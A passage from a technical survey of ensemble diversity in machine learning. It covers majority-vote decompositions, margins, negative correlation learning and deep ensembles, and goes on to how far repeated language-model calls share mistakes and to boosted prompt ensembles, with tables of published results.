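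Kuncheva and Whitaker still thought it right to aim for diverse classifiers, but they doubted that anyone had found a useful way to measure diversity. They noted that the link between diversity and accuracy might be stronger for ensembles built by AdaBoost, whose members vary more. Durrant and Lim (2020), in *A Diversity-aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy*, report extensive experiments that contradict the earlier finding of no clear link.

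### Good and bad diversity

Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, found an exact decomposition for majority votes between two answers, at the price of using the correct labels. On each input, take the share of members that disagree with the majority. Good diversity is the sum of these shares over the inputs where the majority is right, divided by the total number of inputs. Bad diversity is the same quantity for the inputs where the majority is wrong. Then

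error of the vote = average member error − good diversity + bad diversity.

This is because the dissenters are wrong when the majority is right. In those cases, the share of wrong members equals the share of dissenters, and voting removes all of that error. When the majority is wrong, voting discards the dissenters' correct answers.

| Arrangement | Average member error | Good diversity | Bad diversity | Vote wrong |
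|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 30% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Independent (the draw shown earlier) | 30% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 20% |
| Disjoint | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Overlapping pairs | 30% | 3.3% | 13.3% | 40% |

With overlapping pairs, the vote is split on five questions, and the majority is wrong on four of them. This also explains why disagreement predicts the vote so poorly. For three voters, average disagreement is twice the sum of good and bad diversity, while the gain from voting is good diversity minus bad, so two ensembles can have the same average disagreement and opposite gains.

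A member should not join a wrong majority just to reduce bad diversity. If one member switches from wrong to right but the majority stays wrong, bad diversity rises and the average member error falls by the same amount, so the ensemble's error stays the same. One more correct vote may then make the majority right.

Brown and Kuncheva also ran a simulation with two classes arranged like a tilted checkerboard. Their weak pool of classifiers was 2,000 random straight lines, each only slightly better than chance, and they selected a stronger pool from 8,000 such lines. Ensembles from the weak pool improved more on their members' average error, but ensembles from the strong pool were more accurate. With three members, good and bad diversity varied widely from one ensemble to the next, while with 1,001 members, ensembles from the same pool were nearly alike.

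### One decomposition for many losses

A loss is a rule for scoring a prediction against the truth, such as squared error. Wood and colleagues generalised the ambiguity decomposition to many losses and combined it with the split into bias and variance. Apart from noise in the labels, which no method can remove,

expected ensemble loss = average bias + average variance − diversity.

Diversity here is the members' average loss measured against the ensemble's prediction instead of the truth. The identity requires combining the members in a particular way that depends on the loss. For squared error, the ensemble must take the ordinary average of the members' predictions. Classifiers that output probabilities are usually trained on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. For cross-entropy, the ensemble must take the geometric mean of the members'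 probabilities for each answer and rescale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose two members give "spam" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97. Their rescaled geometric mean is 0.897, and its cross-entropy is 0.085 lower than the members' average cross-entropy whether or not the email is spam. Their ordinary average is 0.835. Its cross-entropy is lower by 0.013 if the email is spam and by 0.553 if it is not, so the gain depends on the label, as it does in a vote. Wood and colleagues prove that the ordinary average still never has a higher cross-entropy than the members have on average.

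For votes, bias, variance and diversity are each measured by how much they change the error, rather than by their size. The effect of diversity is the average error of the members minus the error of the vote. With two classes, this equals good diversity minus bad diversity. The effect is negative when the vote has a higher error than the members have on average.

It is less clear which losses allow a label-free identity. *Combining Predictors* claims to prove that only one family of losses does, while Wood and colleagues call the exact conditions an open question.

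The decomposition also explains when diversity predicts accuracy. If bagging adds members of the same kind, average bias and variance stay constant and only diversity changes. Wood and colleagues found that diversity then accounted for more than 99% of the variation in how much the ensemble improved on its members. When they kept ten trees and varied the depth instead, the share fell to about 59%, because bias and variance changed too. In another experiment, bagged networks with 20 hidden units were more diverse than those with 100, but the larger networks made a more accurate ensemble.

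When an ensemble's members are produced by the same random process, their diversity cannot exceed their average variance. This holds for a broad family of losses that includes squared error. At best, diversity cancels the variance and leaves the bias. In large bagged ensembles on California housing data, nearly all the remaining error was bias.

Boosting fits this description less well because its members specialise in different parts of the data. When Wood and colleagues boosted decision stumps on artificial data, average bias and variance changed as the ensemble grew. Average bias is hard to interpret in boosting, since later members need not be accurate on their own.

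### Kappa–error diagrams

Dietterich's comparison of bagged and boosted trees included diagrams that show this specialisation. Each point is a pair of ensemble members, plotted by their average error and their kappa, which Dietterich calculated from the labels they choose, not from whether those labels are right.

Bagged trees form a compact cloud with low error and high kappa, so they are accurate but similar. Boosted trees spread over a much wider area, with lower kappa and often higher error, as reweighting should produce. When Dietterich added wrong labels, the bagged trees became much more diverse. This supports the earlier explanation that bagging benefits because each tree fits different false labels.

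The diagrams suggest a trade-off between accuracy and diversity, and part of it follows from arithmetic. Two members can choose different labels only if at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. With two classes that each member chooses equally often, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. Two members with 5% error each then have a kappa of at least 0.8, while two with 30% error each can have a kappa as low as −0.2.

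Kuncheva and Whitaker expected a similar trade-off in their bagged and random ensembles but found little or no relation between diversity and average accuracy. They suggest that a whole ensemble may behave differently from a single pair, and that the relation may depend on how the ensemble was built. Their choice of diversity measure may also matter, because Q depends on whether the members are right and can reach −1 even for two very accurate members.

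### Margins as a rival explanation

After AdaBoost has stopped making mistakes on the training set, its error on new inputs may keep falling. In 1998, Schapire and colleagues proposed an explanation based on margins instead of diversity. In a weighted vote, an example's margin is the vote weight for the right answer minus the vote weight for the wrong one, divided by the total vote weight. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the vote is right.

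After the three rounds, the vote is right on all ten questions, but its margin on questions 7, 8 and 9 is only 0.08. In a fourth round, A has the lowest weighted error of the three hypotheses, at 18.4%. If the learner returns A again, the smallest margin rises to 0.15. The training error was already zero, so it does not reflect this improvement.

Schapire and colleagues bounded the error on new inputs by the share of training examples with a margin below some chosen value, plus a term for the complexity of the members. That term shrinks with more training examples or a larger chosen margin. It does not depend on the number of rounds, so more rounds need not lead to overfitting.

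Margins and diversity are closely related. In a plain vote of L members with margin m on each example,

average disagreement = L/(2(L − 1)) × average of (1 − m²).

The average margin is 1 − 2ε, where ε is the members' average error. If ε stays the same, more disagreement therefore means the margins vary less. If no two members are wrong on the same question, nine questions have a margin of 1/3 and one has a margin of 1. If the members are identical, the average margin is also 0.4, but seven questions have a margin of 1 and three have a margin of −1.

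Breiman refuted a simple version of the margin explanation, which holds that the ensemble with the largest minimum margin is the most accurate. He used a boosting algorithm designed to make the smallest margin as large as possible. It produced larger margins than AdaBoost but made more mistakes on new data. Reyzin and Schapire later found that its trees were deeper than AdaBoost's. The result does not refute the margin bound, because the bound also depends on the complexity of the ensemble's members.

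AdaBoost reduces a loss on its training set, which is the average of the quantity e^v that determines its example weights. As Wood and colleagues recount, Mease and Wyner (2008) showed that this loss can grow on held-out data, sometimes exponentially, while the share of mistakes falls. A few mistakes with large vote weights can dominate the loss even as the vote gets more answers right, so the loss alone cannot explain AdaBoost's accuracy.

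### Training members to differ

Some methods reward disagreement during training. Negative correlation learning, which Liu and Yao introduced in 1999, trains several networks at the same time and adds a penalty to each network's squared error. The penalty for network i is

λ(fᵢ − f̄) × Σ(fⱼ − f̄), summed over all the other networks j.

It is positive when network i deviates from the average in the same direction as the others combined. All deviations from the average cancel, so the sum over the other networks equals −(fᵢ − f̄). Apart from constant factors, each network therefore minimises

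(fᵢ − y)² − λ(fᵢ − f̄)².

The networks train independently at λ = 0. At λ = 1, the average of these losses equals the ensemble's squared error, by the ambiguity decomposition. *The Use of the Ambiguity Decomposition in Neural Network Ensemble Learning Methods* (2003) showed this after removing an assumption from the original method, and used the result to derive bounds on the method's parameters.

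The two-member example shows why λ needs an upper limit. Suppose the true value is 100 and the members predict 105 − t and 105 + t. The ensemble predicts 105 for every t, while the average penalised loss is 25 + (1 − λ)t². If λ is above 1, training can lower this loss indefinitely by moving the members apart, without improving the ensemble.

According to Brown and Kuncheva, Melville and Mooney's DECORATE method uses artificial examples to make the members disagree with the ensemble wherever possible. Brown and Kuncheva suggest that a more selective method could increase good diversity and suppress bad diversity.

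In AdaBoost, a hypothesis added after A has to correct A's mistakes without giving up too many of its right answers to earn a vote. Disagreeing with A is not enough. In the ten-question example, a hypothesis that always gives the opposite answer to A is right on the three questions A got wrong and wrong on the seven A got right. The weights that follow A give these two groups equal total weight, so the hypothesis has an error of exactly 50% and a vote weight of zero.

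### Forced diversity in large neural networks

Researchers usually build an ensemble of large neural networks by training several copies of the same design independently. The copies differ only because of their random starting values and the randomness of training. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested whether forcing the copies to differ more would help. They trained nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers, using four methods that could encourage or discourage diversity. Three of these methods add a measure of disagreement to the training loss.

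Encouraging diversity helped ensembles of small networks such as ResNet 8, an image classifier with few layers, but consistently hurt ensembles of larger ones such as ResNet 18. Discouraging diversity did not hurt the ensembles of larger networks and sometimes helped them.

Abe and colleagues attribute this partly to predictions that are already confident and correct, which make up most of a large network's output. Suppose two networks each give the right answer a probability of 0.99. Neither probability can rise much, so for the two to differ noticeably, at least one has to fall. If one drops to 0.90, the members' average cross-entropy rises by 0.048, while their diversity increases by only 0.001. By contrast, two networks at 0.5 can move to 0.3 and 0.7 without changing the ensemble's prediction.

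*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) finds that training networks jointly to minimise the ensemble's own loss generally gives worse ensembles than training them independently, even though that loss is what matters in use. The members inflate their apparent diversity without becoming usefully different, which the paper calls "learner collusion". In the two-member example with λ = 1, the loss is 25 for every t, so predictions of 5 and 205 score as well as 104 and 106. If such large deviations fail to cancel on new inputs, the ensemble's error can be very large, and the paper reports a catastrophic effect on new data.

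Diversity need not make the members worse if, for example, it comes from combining networks of different designs. To test this, Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 independently trained networks. Mixed ensembles did slightly better than ensembles of a single design, but using stronger networks helped far more, even though they tended to be less diverse. The best ensembles of decision trees were the most diverse, while the best ensembles of modern networks had very little diversity.

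## How far do repeated calls to one language model share their mistakes?

Repeated calls to one language model use the same trained network and usually the same prompt. The answers differ only because the model picks each word partly at random. The temperature setting controls how random these picks are. The standard way to vote over such calls is self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023. The model works through the same question several times, and the most common final answer wins.

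Calls made this way are independent copies, so they share mistakes to the extent that some questions are harder for the model than others. Two calls per question are enough to measure how much their mistakes overlap.

### What two calls reveal

Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, studies questions with two possible answers. For a fixed model, prompt and temperature, each question has a success probability q, the chance that one fresh call answers it correctly. Two calls are both right with probability q², as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, where θ = 1 − q.

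Let μ be the average of q over all questions, and ν the average of q². The same-question correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the correctness of two calls on the same randomly drawn question:

ρ = (ν − μ²) / (μ(1 − μ)).

The numerator is the variance of q, and ρ reaches 1 if the model always answers some questions correctly and always gets the others wrong.

To estimate ρ, it is enough to call the model twice on each question in a labelled test set. The share of questions on which both calls are right estimates ν, and adding half the share on which exactly one is right gives μ. Here are four possible results for a model that is right on 70% of single calls:

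| Both right | One right | Neither right | ρ | Accuracy of three votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 42% | 9% | 0 | 78.4% |
| 52% | 36% | 12% | 0.14 | 73.6% to 78.7% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.52 | 66.7% to 77.1% |
| 68% | 4% | 28% | 0.90 | 68.3% to 71.9% |

Most rows give a range because the accuracy of a majority vote among three calls is the average of 3q² − 2q³, and two calls per question do not determine the average of q³. Liu proved that the ranges cannot be narrowed without more information.

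Three votes are guaranteed to beat one call if pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. The 52% row meets this condition, because 36% of pairs have exactly one right answer and 12% have none. The 60% row does not, because both shares are 20%.

The test asks whether, after a wrong call, another call on the same question is more likely to be right than wrong. In the 52% row, the first call is wrong 30% of the time, and the first is wrong and the second right 18% of the time, so a second call after a wrong one is right 18/30 = 60% of the time. The least favourable set of questions that fits this row has q = 1 on a quarter of the questions and q = 0.6 on the rest. Voting raises accuracy on the q = 0.6 questions to 64.8%, which gives 73.6% overall. In the 60% row, a second call after a wrong one is right only a third of the time. The least favourable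 set then has q = 1/3 on 45% of the questions, and voting lowers accuracy on those.

A model that fails the test may still benefit from voting. In the 60% row, three votes could raise accuracy by as much as seven percentage points. But three votes cannot change accuracy by more than half the share of questions on which two calls disagree, so in the 68% row the gain or loss is at most two points.

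Passing the test does not guarantee that adding more votes will improve accuracy further. The 52% row is also consistent with q just below 0.5 on 43% of the questions and q = 0.85 on the others. Three votes would then be right about 75% of the time, but an unlimited number would be right only 57% of the time, because a large vote almost always gets a question wrong when q is below 0.5.

For a single forecast instead of a range, Liu assumes that difficulty follows a bell curve. With single-call accuracy fixed at 70%, the forecasts are:

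| ρ | Three votes | Five votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 77.2% | 81.3% | 96.3% |
| 0.20 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 82.0% |
| 0.50 | 71.6% | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| 0.80 | 70.2% | 70.3% | 70.4% |

These forecasts differed from the measured accuracy of three-vote and five-vote ensembles by about 0.2 percentage points on average, across 18 combinations of task, model and temperature.

All of this assumes that the calls are independent given the question. Returning a stored answer or showing the model its earlier answers violates that assumption. Bay and Yearick tested it for ordinary sampling, using records of a small model that had attempted 500 mathematics problems in five separate sessions. A problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions, and the correlation this left within a problem was about 0.0007. Nearly all the correlation between calls came from some problems being harder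 than others.

### Two yes-or-no tasks

Liu measured ρ for three small open models on two tasks. In QQP, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question. Each model answered 8,192 examples per task five times, at three temperatures. The table shows some of the results, with gains in percentage points over a single call.

| Task | Model | Temperature | One call | ρ | Gain from three votes | Gain from five votes |
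|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.2 | 80.7% | 0.88 | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| QNLI | Llama 3.1-8B | 2.0 | 75.5% | 0.42 | +1.62 | +2.47 |
| QNLI | Phi-4-mini | 2.0 | 80.2% | 0.52 | +1.34 | +1.98 |
| QNLI | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 84.2% | 0.98 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| QQP | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.2 | 65.3% | 0.87 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| QQP | Llama 3.1-8B | 2.0 | 60.2% | 0.23 | +1.73 | +2.57 |
| QQP | Phi-4-mini | 0.2 | 70.6% | 0.95 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
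| QQP | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 | 80.9% | 0.86 | +0.03 | +0.04 |

At low temperature, repeated calls make nearly all the same mistakes. Qwen's first two calls on QNLI were both wrong on 1,272 examples and disagreed on only 51. When one call was wrong, another was also wrong about 98% of the time, so voting could correct very few mistakes.

Raising the temperature lowers ρ and makes voting more useful, but makes single calls less accurate. On QQP, Llama at temperature 2.0 reaches about 62.7% after five votes, below the 65.3% of a single call at temperature 0.2. Llama shows the same pattern on QNLI. Phi-4-mini loses less accuracy than Llama when the temperature rises. On QNLI at temperature 2.0, it trails low-temperature Llama by 0.86 points with one call and leads by 1.04 after five votes.

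To try the two-call test on fresh data, Liu chose two high-temperature set-ups in advance and drew 6,144 examples for each:

| Set-up | Both right | One right | Neither right | Guaranteed gain from three votes | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, longer QQP pairs | 2,868 | 2,310 | 966 | at least 0.70 points | 3.22 points |
| Phi-4-mini, QNLI with varied wording | 3,665 | 1,770 | 709 | at least 0.72 points | 4.65 points |

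Both pass the test. The guaranteed gains allow for sampling error at a joint confidence level of 95%. The observed gains, which come from a third call on 1,024 of the examples, are several times larger because the guarantee assumes the least favourable set of questions.

### The most common answer

With more than two possible answers, a vote can succeed even if most calls are wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and spreads its mistakes over seven wrong answers at 10% each. The right answer is the most common one, so a large enough vote will pick it. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time, a large vote will pick that answer.

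A plurality vote picks the most common answer. Bay and Yearick point out that, with more calls, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. On the other questions, more calls make a wrong result more likely.

Coverage, the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer is correct, has no such limit. In the example with the 40% wrong answer, each call is right 30% of the time, so ten calls have a 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97% chance of including the right answer, even though the vote is increasingly likely to pick the wrong one as calls are added. With more calls, coverage keeps rising toward the share of questions on which q is above zero.

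Bay and Yearick measured both quantities on published records of repeated calls. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, while MATH and its subset MATH-500 contain harder competition problems.

| Test | Model | Calls per problem | One call | ρ | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 77% | 0.47 | 87% | 100% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-70B | 10,000 | 93% | 0.41 | 97% | 100% |
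| MATH | Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 27% | 0.48 | not measured | 98% |
| MATH | Llama-3-70B | 10,000 | 48% | 0.61 | not measured | 98% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | about 27% | 0.40 | 45% | 88% |

On MATH-500, voting raised accuracy from 27% to 45% but stopped improving after about 64 calls. By then, the model had produced the right answer at least once on far more than 45% of the problems. The model was right on more than half its attempts for only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where most calls were wrong but were split among different wrong answers.

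These records are from 2024, and the models are small or weak by 2026 standards, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. High coverage is also a weak result at 10,000 calls, because a problem counts as covered if just one attempt is correct.

Each further gain in coverage takes more calls because the remaining problems are the hardest ones. If every problem had the same chance q of being solved by one call, each further call would remove the same fraction of the remaining misses. When q varies, the misses can shrink in proportion to n^(−α), where n is the number of calls and α is small if many problems have a q near zero. Bay and Yearick derive this for one standard family of difficulty distributions. With α = 0.5, halving the misses takes four times as many calls.

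### What 1/ρ limits

The formula for the effective number of independent members, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), seems to contradict the results on MATH-500. With ρ = 0.40, the effective number never exceeds 2.5, yet the vote kept improving up to about 64 calls.

The limit of 1/ρ concerns the precision of a benchmark score, not the accuracy of a vote. A benchmark score is an average over a sample of problems, so even with unlimited calls on each problem, it would still depend on which problems were in the sample. If ρ = 0.5, unlimited calls on 100 problems are as informative as one call on each of 200 problems. Bay and Yearick therefore recommend using extra calls on new problems. They calculate that treating 256 calls per problem as independent would make the margin of error about eleven times too narrow.

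For a single question, the calls are independent, and each one adds information about which answer is the most common. Whether that answer is right depends on how the model's wrong answers are distributed, which ρ does not measure. When ρ is high, voting has little to gain on a yes-or-no question, where all wrong answers are the same, but it can still gain a lot on a question with many possible answers.

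### Reasoning models from 2025

In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) also studied the gap between one call and an unlimited vote, in a larger experiment with newer models. They collected at least 80 answers per problem from 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, most of them trained for long step-by-step reasoning. The problems came from MATH-500, two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions written by experts.

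| Test | Models tested | One call | Unlimited votes | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 11 | 52% to 91% | 73% to 93% | 11 points |
| AIME 2025 | 11 | 37% to 86% | 60% to 90% | 12 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 6 | 58% to 72% | 63% to 73% | 5 points |
| MATH-500 | 7 | 88% to 95% | 94% to 96% | 2 points |

Voting helped every model on every test. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model by OpenAI, had one of the largest gains, from 74.4% to 90.0% on AIME 2025. The answer format probably explains part of this. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so two mistaken solutions rarely end in the same number. GPQA is multiple choice, with three wrong options per question, so mistaken solutions agree more often.

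The strongest models gained the least. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking gained 4.2 points on AIME 2025 and 1.2 points on GPQA Diamond, where its most common answer was wrong on more than a quarter of the questions. The AIME results are coarse, since one problem is worth 3.3 points. Komiyama and colleagues also discarded answers that their program could not read, which helps some of the weaker models.

Approximating an unlimited vote takes only a few calls for many questions. Komiyama and colleagues stop calling the model once the leading answer is very likely to be the model's most common answer. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, an average of three calls per problem gave the same accuracy as a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed 100.

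### The same wrong answer twelve times

Current commercial models also repeat their mistakes. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems on ContractNLI, in which a system decides whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. Nine were language models, and the tenth, Jev, has a built-in multiple-choice interface.

Zhang and colleagues picked one statement for each of 30 contracts and asked the system about it twelve times. They used four forms of the request, which differed in how many other statements the system saw and had to judge, and in what order. The last column below gives the share of all wrong answers that came from statements that received the same wrong answer all twelve times.

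| System | Correct answers | Right all 12 times | Same wrong answer all 12 times | Share of errors from these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.7% | 24 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.3% | 22 | 2 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.5% | 21 | 4 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 81.9% | 22 | 3 | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9% | 19 | 2 | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.6% | 20 | 2 | 34% |
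| Jev 1.13.0 | 79.4% | 23 | 5 | 81% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 79.2% | 18 | 2 | 32% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 77.5% | 17 | 2 | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.4% | 22 | 6 | 85% |

Voting cannot correct a system's answer to a statement it got wrong all twelve times. Such statements account for 72 of GPT-6 Astra's 85 wrong answers. The last column shows that systems with similar accuracy can differ widely in how many of their errors a vote could correct. Jev and the larger Qwen model were right almost equally often, but Jev gave the same wrong answer all twelve times on five statements and Qwen on two. Thirty statements are far too few to rank the systems, and some of the persistent errors may come from questionable labels, since the scoring relies on the existing annotations.

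Zhang and colleagues then ran four of the systems on 93 more contracts, again with twelve answers per statement. Even when all twelve agreed, they were correct only 80% of the time for Jev, 86% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 89% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 92% for Claude Sonnet 5. Majority voting over the recorded answers brought only small and uncertain gains.

### Many easy steps

Voting helps most when q is well above one half on every question. Suppose a task has a million small steps, all of which must be right, and each call gets a step right with probability 0.99. With one call per step, the task almost always fails. With a majority vote of 11 calls per step, a step goes wrong only if at least six calls err, which has a probability of about 4.4 in ten billion, so the whole task fails only about 0.04% of the time.

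Now suppose that on one step in 10,000, q is 0.4 instead. The average error of a single call rises only from 1% to 1.006%. But the task contains 100 such steps, and the vote gets each one right only about 25% of the time, so it will almost certainly get at least one wrong. More calls per step would make this worse if each of these steps has only one plausible wrong answer. If the wrong answers differ from one another, a plurality vote could still succeed.

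Breaking a task into simple steps can make voting very effective, but only if there is no step on which the model usually makes the same mistake. Average accuracy cannot establish this, because a few such steps barely affect it. Calling the model several times on each type of step and checking the answers is more informative.

### Varied requests

If calls share mistakes because they share a prompt, rewording the prompt might help. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing, for each of the 30 statements, twelve identical requests with three calls on each of the four forms.

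| System | Accuracy, identical requests | Accuracy, varied requests | Same wrong answer every time, identical | Same wrong answer every time, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 80.6% | 79.2% | 5 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.3% | 83.3% | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.7% | 77.8% | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 85.3% | 5 | 1 |

When the requests were identical, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all twelve times on each of the 30 statements, so a vote would have added nothing. Varying the request affected Claude Sonnet 5 most clearly. Its answer never changed on 23 statements, down from 29, and its persistent errors fell from five to one. But the number of statements it got right all twelve times also fell by two. Persistent errors hardly changed for the other systems.

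Different wordings can also lower the average accuracy. In Liu's QNLI set-up with varied wording, each call used a standard question with probability 9/16 and one of seven alternatives otherwise. On the 1,024 examples with a third call, three votes reached 81.2% accuracy, while a single call with the standard question reached 84.3%. Voting recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the weaker wordings.

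Bay and Yearick predict that settings which spread the answers more widely will raise the limit on plurality voting. They have published a plan to test this with different temperatures and prompts but have not yet run the test. Spreading the answers helps only if it takes more votes from the leading wrong answer than from the right one. If the prompt wordings are drawn at random, the calls are still independent copies, so their errors cannot be complementary.

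### Different models

Voting across calls to several models can give the right answer even when voting across calls to any one of them would give a wrong answer. Suppose model A gives the right answer 40% of the time and the wrong answer X 45% of the time, while model B gives the right answer 35% of the time and a different wrong answer, Y, 50% of the time. If half the calls go to each model, the right answer gets 37.5% of the votes, Y gets 25% and X gets 22.5%. This works because the two models' most common wrong answers differ. If B gave X instead of Y, X would win with 47.5%.

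Komiyama and colleagues found a case on AIME 2025 where mixing two models beat the better one alone. With unlimited votes, GPT-OSS-20B reaches 90.0% and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 about 73%, but a suitable mixture of the two reaches 93.3%. That gain over GPT-OSS-20B is one problem out of 30, and an algorithm chose each model's share of the calls using the correct answers to the same problems.

Choosing the shares on one set of problems and scoring the mixture on another is a fairer test. When Komiyama and colleagues chose the shares on AIME 2024 and applied them to AIME 2025, the mixture matched or beat its best member in 106 of 165 combinations of three models and did worse in the other 59.

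The same caution applies to Liu's yes-or-no tasks. Combining recorded answers from Llama and Qwen on QQP gives an estimated ρ of 0.42, and five votes raise the accuracy from 72.7% to 77.9%. That gain is twice the largest that voting gives any single model in the experiment. But Qwen alone is right on 81.2% of single calls, so mixing in Llama's weaker answers lowers accuracy by more than voting raises it. On QNLI, the best mixture of three models reaches 82.4%, compared with 84.2% for one call to Qwen.

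Models by different developers may still share many mistakes. Bay and Yearick cite a 2026 study by Kohli of nine language models that judged other models' answers. The average correlation between the errors of two judges was about 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of members, nine such judges are equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones, and a panel of any size with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than three.

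## Can labelled mistakes steer a model's next calls?

A developer who has a set of questions with correct answers can find the ones a prompted model gets wrong and use them to build the next prompt. In the most direct test, prompts built from hard questions beat randomly built prompts by about two percentage points on three of four benchmarks, with the same number of calls. That test dates from 2023 and used a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. Later experiments with other ways of focusing later calls on earlier mistakes gave mixed results.

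### What the weights can change

When a developer boosts a language model, the hypothesis is the model plus whatever the developer adds to it, such as an instruction, worked examples or an adapter (a small set of extra trained parameters). The weak learner is the procedure that builds this addition from weighted labelled questions.

If the developer sends the same prompt again, AdaBoost's weights on the questions can't affect the model's answers, because neither the prompt nor the questions contain them. A model that always picks its most likely next word will repeat its earlier answers. After AdaBoost's update, those answers have a weighted error of exactly one half, so AdaBoost gives them no vote.

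With random sampling, the second set of answers differs somewhat from the first. Take questions with two possible answers, an error rate of ε and a same-question correlation of ρ. On average, the second call errs on a share ε + ρ(1 − ε) of the questions that the first got wrong, and on a share ε(1 − ρ) of those it got right. The update gives each group half the weight, so the average edge of the second call is

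½ − ½(ε + ρ(1 − ε)) − ½ε(1 − ρ) = (1 − ρ)(½ − ε).

Reweighting multiplies the edge by 1 − ρ. For Qwen2.5-7B on QNLI at low temperature, Liu's figures (an error of 15.8% and a ρ of 0.98) imply that the edge falls from 0.342 to 0.007. Even this small edge comes from random variation between calls, since the second call is no better at the hard questions than the first. Reweighting can help only if the weights change the model's input or the model itself.

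### One prompt, random prompts and boosted prompts

Pitis, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Prompt Ensembles for Large Language Models*, change the worked examples that the model sees before each question. Their method builds ten prompts:

1. Start with an ordinary prompt that contains a few worked examples.
2. Use the latest prompt to answer every training question ten times, and add these answers to the ones from earlier prompts.
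3. Keep the questions that at least one answer so far got right. Take the 24 with the smallest share of right answers and draw eight of them at random.
4. For each of the eight, choose one of the model's own solutions that reached the right answer, at random from the five with the most steps. These eight worked examples form the next prompt.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are ten prompts.

The model then answers each new question ten times with each prompt, and the most common of the 100 answers wins.

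Pitis and colleagues compared this with two alternatives that also used 100 answers per question. One took all 100 from a single prompt, and the other took ten from each of ten prompts, with examples drawn at random from the training questions. The model was OpenAI's Codex, and the training sets had 71 to 285 labelled questions. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Test | Test questions | One prompt | Ten random prompts | Ten boosted prompts |
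|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA (algebra, multiple choice) | 254 | 57.0% | 61.3% | 63.4% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1,319 | 81.0% | 83.2% | 85.2% |
| MMLU sample (57 subjects, multiple choice) | 570 | 70.2% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 420 | 36.8% | 36.5% | 38.7% |

Boosted prompts came first on all four tests. Their lead over random prompts on MMLU is small enough to be chance, since a three-run average has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points there. Variation between runs can't easily explain the other leads. But every run used the same test questions, and the lead on AQUA is about five questions.

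Random prompts account for much of the gain over a single prompt, contributing 4.3 of the 6.4 points on AQUA and 2.2 of the 4.2 points on GSM8K. Refocusing on hard questions added the remaining gain of about two points on each.

The method differs from AdaBoost in two ways. It ignores questions that the model has never solved, which AdaBoost would weight most heavily, and it gives all its prompts equal votes. When Pitis and colleagues tried vote weights modelled on AdaBoost's, two of the four scores rose and two fell, all by half a point or less.

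### Better examples or fewer shared mistakes?

Hard questions may make better worked examples, whether or not they reduce shared mistakes. Pitis and colleagues also tested a single prompt with deliberately complex examples, again with 100 answers per question. It scored 85.1% on GSM8K, practically the same as the ten boosted prompts. It scored 40.4% on competition mathematics, 1.7 points above the boosted prompts, and 60.7% on AQUA, 2.7 points below them. When boosting started from this complex prompt, no score changed by more than half a point.

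Separating the two explanations would require each prompt's own accuracy and the correlation between the prompts' errors. Pitis and colleagues report the accuracy of the ensembles but no error correlations. They also map the GSM8K questions by similarity, and later prompts cover regions of the map that the first one did not cover. This is evidence that the examples differ, but prompts with different examples can still fail on the same questions.

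They repeated part of the comparison on three other models, with 40 answers per question and a single run:

| Model | Test | One prompt | Random prompts | Boosted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | AQUA | 72.0% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 86.7% | 87.7% | 88.2% |
| Davinci | AQUA | 53.1% | 53.9% | 55.9% |
| Davinci | GSM8K | 69.6% | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Curie | AQUA | 18.1% | 18.5% | 14.2% |
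| Curie | GSM8K | 3.9% | 3.0% | 3.2% |

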